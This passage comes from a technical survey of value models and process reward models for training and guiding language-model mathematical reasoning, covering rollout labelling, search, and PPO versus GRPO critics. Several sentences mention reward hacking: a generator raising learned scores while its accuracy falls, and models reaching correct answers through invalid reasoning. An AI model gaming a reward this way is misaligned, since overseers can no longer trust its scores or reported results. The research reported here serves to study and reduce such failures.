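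Low values cause a different problem for hard labels. All eight rollouts from a prefix of value 0.1 fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), and the hard label then marks the prefix as wrong even if every step in it is correct. The risk of at least one such error grows with the number of prefixes in a solution. If a correct solution has ten prefixes, each with a value of 0.3, any one of them has only a 6% chance of being mislabeled, but there is a 45% chance that at least one is.

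### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labels up to the first mistake are enough to train a step verifier, so a program that can locate that mistake does not need an estimate at every step. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) present OmegaPRM, a method that locates it by binary search. They start with a solution with a wrong answer, cut it in the middle and sample eight rollouts from there. If any rollout succeeds, they assume that the error is in the second half, and if none does, they look in the first. They repeat this on the chosen half until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

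In the paper's example, the success rate is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so three estimates place the first error at step 7. With k rollouts per estimate, the number of rollouts for a solution of M steps grows as k log M, compared with kM for checking every step. Luo and colleagues divide solutions into about 16 pieces, so the search needs roughly 4 estimates and 32 rollouts, while a full check would need 128.

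OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts and searches some of them for errors. It favours rollouts that reached a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success rate, since the generator should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same amount of computation, full checking produced 200,000 labelled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Binary search on 16 pieces accounts for only about a factor of four, so most of the gain probably comes from reusing rollouts. Examples that share a beginning are less useful for training a verifier than the same number of unrelated ones.

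Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of these examples. Verifiers trained on soft labels judged individual steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. In the paper's headline result, Gemini Pro's score on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the verifier weighted the votes of 64 solutions. But unweighted majority voting already reached 67.2%, so the verifier added 2.2 points.

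Binary search saves rollouts by treating each estimate as correct. If a correct first half has a value of 0.1, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail, and the search then uses its remaining rollouts in the wrong half. If the first half contains an error that the completer can repair, the search may wrongly move on to the second half. To limit such cases, Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for the model, but this also leaves the verifier without examples from the hardest problems.

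A later method, EpicPRM, adapts the binary search to the difficulty of the question. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that first errors come early in solutions to hard questions and late in solutions to easy ones, so they started the search near where they expected the error. They also began with 16 rollouts and added more until over ten had succeeded, so hard questions got more. Labelling took 64.39% less computation than checking the steps in order, though any binary search would have achieved part of that reduction.

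### Whose value the rollouts measure

More rollouts reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct for using the wrong completer. The share of successes converges on the completer's chance of finishing correctly from the prefix, and another model's chance may be very different. For example, if a half-finished proof needs an unusual substitution next, a strong model might find it in 80% of attempts and a weak one in 5%. If the labels come from the strong model, a search that uses them to guide the weak model will tend to choose prefixes that the weak model rarely finishes.

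In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how the completer affects hard labels. They used four open models to label the solutions in ProcessBench and compared these labels with the human ones. They also measured how often each model solved each question from the beginning, a success rate they call *self-confidence*. On questions that a completer rarely solved, its labels tended to put the first error too early, because it failed even from correct prefixes. On questions that the stronger Qwen completer usually solved, its labels tended to put the error too late, because it repaired the mistake and still reached the answer.

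Ding and colleagues treat both patterns as noise. That is right if the labels are meant to show which steps are correct, but many of them may be accurate as estimates of value. If a weak model almost never succeeds from a correct prefix, the value of that prefix for that model is close to 0.

Training a generator can also make old labels out of date. Before reinforcement learning, using the *Math-Shepherd* verifier to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After training had improved the generator, the verifier reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%, and the verifier's lead on GSM8K shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verifier was too weak for the improved generator. Its labels may also have been out of date, since they reflected what a different model could do from each prefix.

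Guided search changes how a prefix continues, even when the model stays the same. Sun, Li and colleagues define value for a *policy*, the rule that chooses each next step. The policy is the generator alone in plain sampling, while in beam search it also includes the number of candidates and the verifier that picks among them.

Sampling several continuations can reverse the ranking of two prefixes, as in the example from Rashid and colleagues. From 4, 4 and 10, the generator writes the one useful step half the time and then finishes correctly nine times in ten, so the value is 0.45. From a second prefix, every possible next step leads to success 60% of the time, so plain sampling favours the second, 0.60 to 0.45. Suppose instead that a program samples four next steps, a perfect verifier chooses the best, and the generator finishes by itself. At least one of the four is the useful step with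 probability 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94, so the first prefix now succeeds 84% of the time (0.94 × 0.9), while the second stays at 60%.

A program could measure value under search by running the whole search from every prefix, but this would take many times more compute. The measured values would also change during training, because the search depends on the verifier being trained on them. Labels from plain rollouts are the practical choice, but they undervalue prefixes that have one excellent continuation among many bad ones.

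### Getting more from the same rollouts

From k rollouts alone, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than the share that succeeds. Sun, Li and colleagues prove this, then look for extra information in rollouts that the program has already paid for. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next step, so the success rate measured after the next step is also evidence about the current one. Their method, ComMCS, combines the two:

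estimate = c × (share from this prefix) + (1 − c) × (share from the next prefix)

In the baker problem, the best weight for "48 rolls" is c ≈ 0.85. With eight rollouts at each prefix, this weight reduces the variance from 0.0215 to 0.0183, about what 9.4 rollouts would give without it. The improvement is small because the next step matters so much, leading to a value of either 0.95 or 0.10. If it led to 0.73 or 0.83 with equal probability, the best weight would be about a half and the result would be as good as using 15 rollouts. In the paper's simulation, eight rollouts with weighting are about as good as ten without it.

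The combined estimate is unbiased only if next steps appear in the data as often as the generator writes them. Collecting data as OmegaPRM does, with a method that favors rollouts that went wrong, would make the estimates too low.

Sun, Li and colleagues tested ComMCS on 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. In best-of-32 on MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of a verifier based on DeepSeekMath-7B from 23.6% to 25.8%, but one based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed at 29.0%. In beam search, the two verifiers gained 0.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. A fixed weight of 0.9 also reached 25.8% with the DeepSeekMath verifier in best-of-32, so the procedure for choosing c may not be essential.

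Li and colleagues leave the labels as they are and train a model, BetaPRM, to predict how far to trust its own estimate. Ordinary training treats 8 successes in 16 rollouts as a target of exactly 0.5, although another 16 might give 5 or 11. BetaPRM instead outputs a probability distribution over the value. One number, μ, is the mean, and another, κ, sets how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The standard deviation is

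σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.5, a κ of 3 gives σ = 0.25 and a κ of 99 gives σ = 0.05. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the observed number of successes, so it penalizes a confident prediction heavily when it is wrong and a vague one mildly almost regardless of the observed count. σ measures uncertainty about the value, not about the result of a single rollout. Even if a prefix's value is known to be exactly 0.5, the next rollout is equally likely to succeed or fail.

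Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on problems that include images, using 16 rollouts per prefix. In best-of-16 selection with four base networks, it beat a standard model trained on the same data by 1.29 to 3.37 points on average, while its ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed. Some of the gain may come from BetaPRM's selection rule rather than better value estimates, because that rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, unlike the standard model's.

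They also used σ to decide when to stop sampling. The program generates solutions in batches and stops when the top solution's pessimistic score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it takes another strong solution, cuts it at a weak or uncertain step and samples new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly on all four benchmarks. Accuracy was lower when the program estimated uncertainty from μ alone, so κ provided useful information.

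### Correcting the labels

SCAN tries to remove the effect of the completer's ability from the label. Ding and colleagues divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1. If a strong model succeeds 80% of the time from the start and 40% after the step, the corrected label is 0.5. A weak model with rates of 40% and 20% gives the same label. They use these corrected labels only within two steps of the first apparent error, and hard labels elsewhere.

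To reduce the number of rollouts, they sample them only for solutions with wrong answers, on questions that the completer usually solves. They add correct solutions to those questions to the training set without further checks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, the labelling took 6% of the usual computation. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.9 on ProcessBench when simply asked to judge solutions. Training on these labels raised its score to 56.8, and adding data from two more completers raised it to 59.1.

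EpicPRM uses a similar ratio and marks a step as correct if the success rate stays above half its starting level. A prefix with a value of 0.1 therefore counts as wrong on an easy question that starts at 0.8, but as correct on a hard one that starts at 0.1. Both adjustments make rollouts better at finding errors, but they discard the absolute success rate, which a search could use to compare prefixes from different questions. This matters less within a single question, because dividing every value by the same number preserves the order, except where SCAN's cap makes different values equal.

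Unit tests can check a finished program more reliably than a matching final number can check a solution in mathematics. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses test results to correct the noisy rollout labels on unfinished programs. It treats each function as a step, gives each label an adjustable correction, and tunes the corrections so that a verifier trained on the adjusted labels better predicts which finished programs pass their tests. Choosing among eight programs from OpenAI's o4-mini, FunPRM solved 80.9% of 131 problems on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, compared with 77.1% for o4-mini alone and 79.4% (two fewer problems) for an outcome verifier.

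Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) avoid most of the rollouts in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They give a language model the right answer and several wrong ones, and measure how much a step changes the probability of each. A step's score is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer minus the average rise for the wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the only wrong one, the score is ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

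Labelling this way took 84% less time than eight rollouts per step and generated 98% fewer tokens, and the resulting verifier was slightly better at telling right steps from wrong ones. But the score now measures how likely the model is to state the answer immediately, without the rest of the working, so it no longer estimates V. The first steps of a solution may reveal little about that likelihood, and the labels for early steps were noisy. A version that used rollouts for the first step and the faster score for the rest did a little better, while still taking 70% less time than rollouts for every step.

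### Rollouts compared with a value network

Reinforcement learning is a direct test of whether rollouts are worth the computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training language models, makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO usually estimates advantages with a second network, called a value network, trained alongside the generator. The value network learns much like the outcome-supervised value model described earlier, except that the generator keeps changing.

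Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's value network with nine rollouts from each step and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO in every case, and also beat methods that give every token in a solution the same credit.

To see why, they ran 256 rollouts from each step and treated the result as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while the accuracy of estimates from nine rollouts stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training.

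Those figures are surprisingly high for nine rollouts. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. So most of the prefixes must have had values near 0 or 1, where the sampling error is small. This fits the paper's finding that most steps barely change the chance of success.

The value network did much worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, the network picked the best step close to 20% of the time, the rate expected from random choice, while the rollouts picked it far more often.

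The network seemed well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in final marks. It could have done this largely by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help in choosing between two steps on the same problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, while those of the rollouts shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised the beginnings, which resemble the training data, and could not generalise to the more varied text that follows.

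Rollouts made each round of training take up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. The smaller model did better with nine rollouts per step than with three or one, and the extra sampling saved at least as much training time as it added.

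Even one rollout per step worked reasonably well, although a single rollout can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. Training can use such noisy estimates because it averages over thousands of steps, and unbiased errors tend to cancel. But a beam search acts on each score once, so an unlucky estimate can permanently remove the best prefix. Enough rollouts for training may therefore be far too few for search.

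The experiment tested one kind of value network, which had to learn from single outcomes while the generator changed. A value model trained on a large, fixed set of rollouts might rank steps better. The solutions were also short, at most 1,024 tokens. A trace 30 times as long, cut at the same spacing, would require about 900 times as much rollout text.

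## Value models for long reasoning traces

Traces close to that length are now common. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used about 6 million tokens to write 256 solutions to each problem from a 2025 math competition, or roughly 23,500 tokens each. If a line averages 20 tokens, each solution has nearly 1,200 lines. Sampling eight rollouts after every line would then take about 110 million tokens per solution.

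### Why step labels suit long traces badly

Deciding what to label would be hard even with unlimited computing power. In a grade-school solution, a line usually contains one calculation. A long trace contains remarks such as "let me check that", calculations that the generator abandons halfway, and single ideas that take fifty lines. A label for one of those lines often has no clear meaning.

Self-correction causes more trouble for labels that stop at the first error. Suppose a model makes a mistake at token 500 of a 20,000-token trace, tries two more approaches and succeeds with the last. The labels would leave out the final 97.5% of the trace, including the approach that worked.

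DeepSeek gave similar reasons in January 2025 for training its R1 model without process reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers had trouble dividing general reasoning into small, well-defined steps and telling whether each one was right. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the generator learns to get high scores without giving better answers, and that the reward model needs retraining. They had also tried search guided by a value model, but could not train the value model well enough for the generator to keep improving through search.

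Only the first two reasons are specific to steps. Reward hacking can affect any learned score, and a later version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), makes the same objection to outcome models. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used only rules that check the answer and its format.

The later version also contains an argument against value models. As outputs get longer, the generator reflects and revises more, so it may contradict what it wrote at the start. This makes the final result harder to predict from a partial response.

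In the two-state model with a repair rate of 0.2, being on track with 20 steps left raises a chain's chance of finishing on track by less than one percentage point (0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.007). An accurate value model would therefore give on-track and off-track prefixes nearly the same score, which would be little help in choosing between them. Real traces don't always behave like this. When Jeon and colleagues cut failed solutions at ten points, the chance of success often dropped sharply at one of them. A value model that detected such drops could be very useful.

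### Labelling tokens instead of steps

Labeling every token avoids the need to define steps. In *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers designed the older outcome and step verifiers to choose among finished solutions. Outcome verifiers learn from one label copied to every token, so they learn value only indirectly. Verifiers trained on rollout labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, may give a whole step a 0 when only its last few tokens are wrong, which underrates promising beginnings.

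Their method needs no extra rollouts. They sample many solutions to each problem, 100 for GSM8K and 25 for MATH. For each token, they find all the solutions that are identical up to that point and label the token with the share that end correctly. In their example, three solutions begin with the same words and only one is right, so the shared tokens are labeled 1/3. One solution then diverges and fails, so the rest of its tokens get 0. The other two continue together with labels of 1/2 until they split, after which one gets 0 and the other 1.

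These labels are the same averages that a token-level outcome verifier learns from copied marks. In the earlier example, where three of ten solutions were right, the squared error with copied marks can be rewritten as

3(1 − v)² + 7v² = 10(v − 0.3)² + 2.1

With the new labels, the loss is 10(v − 0.3)², which differs from the loss with copied marks only by a constant. The constant has no effect on training, so across a whole dataset both methods push the network towards the same scores. The new labels mainly reduce noise, because training uses small batches and copied marks pull the score towards 1 for one solution and towards 0 for another.

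Value estimates accordingly improved only modestly. With Mistral-7B as the generator, the typical error fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Search results improved more. On 500 MATH problems, beam search guided by the new model, with 40 candidates per step, reached 39.3% with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B generator, compared with 36.8% for both the outcome verifier and the *Math-Shepherd* verifier. With a Llama 3 8B generator, it reached 45.0%, compared with 42.4% for the outcome verifier and 42.2% for the *Math-Shepherd* verifier. On GSM8K, the gain over the outcome verifier was less than a percentage point. The new model came last on MATH when used to select among 256 finished solutions from Llama 3 8B, scoring 43.4%, against 43.8% for the outcome verifier and 44.4% for the *Math-Shepherd* verifier.

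The method is of little use on long traces. A 20,000-token trace is likely to diverge from all the others in its first few lines, so nearly all its labels would be the copied marks that the method was meant to replace.

### Value-guided search

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a value model for long traces. They collected 14 traces per problem from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each trace at four random points, and had the smallest model write one rollout from each cut, for a total of 56 rollouts per problem. They then dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, about a tenth of the total, which left 2.5 million rollouts for 45,000 problems.

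Cutting traces at random points removes the need for step boundaries, and the number of rollouts no longer depends on the number of lines. As with copied marks, the network has to average out the noise over similar prefixes. It also trains on prefixes that the small model might never write, though the labels still measure that model's chance of finishing them.

Each rollout is classed as correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. The value model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, predicts this class at every token, and the probability it assigns to "correct" is the value estimate. The unfinished class matters because up to half of the small model's ordinary responses hit the length limit before finishing. The value is the chance of reaching the right answer within that limit, so a long detour can lower it even if every line is correct.

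The search generates solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256, the program samples 256 blocks, keeps the 128 partial solutions with the highest values, and samples two alternative next blocks for each. At larger budgets, it runs several separate searches to keep the solutions varied. At the end, it chooses an answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighting each by its value score. Solutions averaged about 11,200 tokens, so the program scored each one only two or three times during the search.

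Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from four competitions, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the generator and a budget of 256. (The abstract gives the budget for the main result as 64, but the results table and opening figure give 256.) Plain majority voting scored 39.7%.

| Scoring model | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
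| Outcome model trained on the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| *Math-Shepherd* verifier, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math step verifier, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Value-guided search beat majority voting by six percentage points. Weighting the votes by value scores accounted for 3.5 of those points, and search added the other 2.5, equivalent to three problems out of 120. Search brought no comparable benefit when the program returned the single highest-scoring solution instead of taking a vote.

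The two 7-billion-parameter verifiers were trained on much shorter solutions by other models, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the long traces differed too much from that training data. The verifiers' poor results therefore don't establish that predicting value works better than checking steps. The outcome model is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as the value model. It was trained only to rank complete responses, but its scores for unfinished ones still improved the search. This supports the earlier evidence that some of what a network learns about finished text also applies to prefixes.

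Choosing blocks at random gave worse results than choosing them by value, so the value model did help guide the search. Blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens also gave worse results. A few dozen tokens rarely change the chance of success by much, so with short blocks the program may have been choosing mostly on errors in the scores.

The benefit shrank with stronger generators. With the 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With the 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64, search averaged 61.0% and majority voting 59.6%. On the 2025 AIME, one of the four competitions, search scored lower than majority voting, 59.6% to 67.0%, a gap of about two of the 30 problems. Though small, a gap like this is what one would expect, because the value model learned how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds. Wang and colleagues recommend training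 new value models on rollouts from more capable generators.

### The consistency condition

All these methods train the network towards final results. Another source of information is the relation between neighbouring prefixes. For a fixed generator, the true value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes that can come next:

V(prefix) = Σ P(next | prefix) × V(prefix + next)

In the baker problem, this rule gives "48 rolls" a value of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If a value model scores "48 rolls" at 0.60 but its two continuations at 0.95 and 0.10, the scores are inconsistent, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. Training must also include real results, because a model that scores every prefix 0.5 is consistent too.

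*Temporal-difference training* turns the condition into a training target by moving each prefix's score towards the model's own score for the next prefix, rather than towards the final mark. Only the last prefix's score moves directly towards the mark. Suppose the model scores "48 rolls" at 0.60, the generator writes "8 bags", which scores 0.95, and the solution then fails through an unlucky slip, earning a final mark of 0. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to the target, training on the final mark lowers the score for "48 rolls" to 0.54, while temporal-difference training raises it to 0.635, closer to the true value of 0.78.

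The target is less noisy because it excludes the randomness after the next step. For "48 rolls", the variance of the final mark is 0.172, while the variance of the next score is 0.116 if the model scores the next prefixes correctly. But the model is learning from its own scores, so if it overrates "8 bags", it will come to overrate "48 rolls" too. The effect of the final mark also spreads backwards only one token at a time, which is slow in a trace of 20,000 tokens.

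*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) combines both targets to improve reward models, which score how much people like a response. These models normally learn only from the score at the last token. Nikulkov adds two terms to the training loss. One penalises the difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other penalises the difference between each token's score and the next token's. In both terms, training treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, the second term would also pull each score towards the one before it.

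The second term, called "smoothness", still allows sudden changes. A correct value can jump when the generator makes a surprising mistake, as long as the expected change beforehand was zero.

The models had to predict which of two responses people would prefer, given only the first half of each. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. The final-score term provided most of the improvement in experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy reached 77.9% with that term alone, 61.1% with the smoothness term alone, and 84.7% with both.

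A version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error. The best earlier model trained only on outcomes scored slightly lower, at 43.2, while a much larger verifier trained on step labels scored 78.3. Some of that gap is expected, because a value model should not mark down an error that the generator will probably repair.

Nikulkov found that the scores only approximated the expected final reward, with larger errors on shorter prefixes. The preference models also learned from responses of at most 1,024 tokens, so the gains may not extend to long reasoning traces.

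### A score that can only fall

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect steps to the final result in another way, called conditional reward modelling. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that step t enters a "wrong state", from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, given that no earlier step did so. The probability that the solution has avoided a wrong state up to step t is

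S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

This has the same form as the formula for first-error labels, but a mistake the generator can repair need not count as a wrong state, which suits self-correcting traces better. Training makes S high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones, and teaches the model to locate the first wrong state.

For a finished solution, S is the probability that the answer is correct. For an unfinished solution, S measures only whether the prefix is still viable, although Zhang and colleagues also describe it as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. Suppose each of ten steps has a 5% chance of entering a wrong state. Before the first step, S is 1, but the chance of a correct answer is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Since S can never rise, it also breaks the consistency condition whenever any risk lies ahead. It can still rank two prefixes correctly if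 they face similar risks later.

When used to choose among 128 finished solutions that Qwen2.5-3B wrote for each MATH problem, the method reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for a standard step model and 49.2% for an outcome model trained on the same data. When Zhang and colleagues used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the generator improved about as much as it did with rewards based on checked answers. With some other learned rewards, the reward kept rising while the generator's accuracy fell.

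### Value networks in reinforcement learning

PPO, the reinforcement learning method that uses a value network, has lost ground as traces have grown. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

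If 4 of 16 solutions are right, every token in a right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. DeepSeek chose this method partly because a value network is usually about as large as the generator, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists recent systems from other Chinese developers (Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax) that also have no value network.

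Some of PPO's difficulties come from its settings. PPO usually calculates a token's advantage by adding up the changes in value from that token onward, weighting each change λ times as much as the one before. With λ = 0, the advantage is just the immediate change in value. With λ = 1, the intermediate changes cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value of the current prefix. At the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the end (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). In a long trace, nearly every token's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the value network's estimates, even when they are bad.

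DeepSeek tested this with a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. *CVPO* (2026) identifies this fading of the reward and a poor starting point for the value network as the main faults of standard PPO on long chains. Two variants from 2025 were designed to make value networks usable on such chains. VC-PPO addressed the unstable training, and VAPO also adjusted λ to response length and beat GRPO on several mathematics tests.

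Developers often copy the value network from a reward model that has learned to score only finished responses. Nikulkov found that such a network needs 20 to 30 rounds to become accurate, and meanwhile the generator learns from bad estimates. *T1* (2026) still uses PPO with a full-size value network to train agents for long command-line tasks. It trains the value network for one pass over a set of tasks before training the generator. *T1* also found that the value network had to learn much faster than the generator. In one set of runs, raising its learning rate from 10 to 20 times the generator's changed the explained variance from −39, far worse than always guessing the average, to +0.11.

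Even a stable value network may miss changes within a solution. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and compared the value network's scores with estimates from 128 to 256 rollouts per prefix. The rollout estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the network's scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This fits the earlier finding that PPO's value network was little better than chance at choosing the best next step. If λ is 1 and the scores are flat, every token in a solution gets almost the same advantage, much as in GRPO, which has no value network.

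Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from splitting the training loss. If a solution of T tokens has the final mark R, and the network gives it scores vₜ with an average of v̄, then

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the scores within the solution

For a correct solution, scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.187, while a constant 0.6 gives 0.160. The network therefore reduces its loss on any one solution by making its scores flatter. The proof that copied marks lead to the true value still holds, because it averages over many solutions that continue each prefix. With few solutions per prefix, the network may never learn which changes in value are real.

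The second explanation is that neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, so they lead to almost identical updates. The network learns little more from training on all of them than from training on a few, and training on all of them may make the prefixes' scores more alike.

Their remedy is to train the value network at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose substantially for the smaller generator and slightly for the larger one:

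| Generator | PPO | GRPO | PPO with three or four training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

Accuracy depended heavily on where the points were placed. With three random points, the smaller generator reached only 36.6%, slightly less than with ordinary PPO. Using fewer points is therefore not enough, contrary to what the first explanation alone might suggest. Fixed, widely spaced points may work better because they avoid near-duplicates and always cover the end of the response. Adding the fourth point raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and greatly reduced repetitive text.

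*TPPO* (2026) also reports value networks that predict a rise where rollouts show a fall. In its solution, the network predicts the change in value at each position, and the running total of these changes gives the value. A sudden drop then requires one large output at the right position, instead of a different estimate at every later token.

GRPO partly accounts for intermediate value. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under common settings, GRPO is equivalent to a method that rewards each shared prefix by the average result of the solutions that contain it. If three solutions begin with the same sentence and one is right, training adds up the updates from all three, so the shared sentence gets the credit due to a prefix with an estimated value of 1/3. Token-supervised value models use the same estimate, which has the same limit in GRPO.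 After a solution diverges from the rest of its group, all its remaining tokens get equal credit.

*Unlocking the Critic* attributes the instability of value networks on long chains to the way developers update the generator, rather than to anything inherent in the networks. It reports that the instability recedes when each update is small and has low variance. The paper also describes freezing a value network after ordinary training, correcting its scores to match observed success rates, and using them as the only reward for further training. With the continuous value score as the reward, the generator at first surpassed one trained on checked answers, but then lost the gain.

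## What a value estimate leaves out

Even an exact value doesn't show whether the reasoning so far is valid or whether the last step helped. A finished solution with the right answer has a value of 1 even if its argument is nonsense. If a prefix has a value of 0.8, the last step may have raised it from 0.3 or lowered it from 0.9.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model reaches the right answer through incorrect reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and reported two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems where the model's final answer is wrong. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step.

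One version of the model was trained only on whether its final answers were right. In one problem, it had to find how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12. With majority voting, this version had a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of a version trained to imitate human solutions, but its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the other version. These trace errors are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators must find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

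Uesato and colleagues also trained a verifier by copying each solution's final mark to all its steps, which makes it a value model. Its scores agreed 85% of the time with human labels for whether the steps so far were correct, but only 77% of the time with the copied marks, which early steps rarely determine. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the network than working out the answer. Choosing solutions with this verifier cut the imitator's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. On school problems, a value model can therefore also serve as a rough step verifier. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold in other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step is unlikely to lead to the right answer.

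In harder mathematics, solutions that reach the right answer often contain an error. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by twelve open models and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to mark the first error in each. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% because no three out of five did. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. On two sets of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it was 32.2% and 51.8%. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error, and newer models may make fewer errors. A perfect value model would still give all of these solutions a score of 1, because their final answers are right.

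### Three kinds of label, two tests

To do well on ProcessBench, a verifier has to name the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, or declare the solution sound. Its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions it passes. With a = 35.2% and b = 71.9%, the score is 47.3. A verifier that passes everything scores 0.

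In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of training labels. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions by Qwen models twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model whether each step was correct. The third source was 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter network separately on each set. They tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, which the Qwen team also built, and on how well they chose among eight solutions to each problem in seven other benchmarks.

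| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests, and no verifier beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

The verifiers trained on the judge's labels and on rollout labels learned from the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them on ProcessBench comes from the labels. The human labels covered different solutions, so comparisons with the verifier trained on them are less controlled. Although the human labels covered only MATH problems, that verifier did best on the harder sets. It scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH, compared with 36.1 for the verifier trained on the judge's labels and 19.8 for the one trained on rollout labels.

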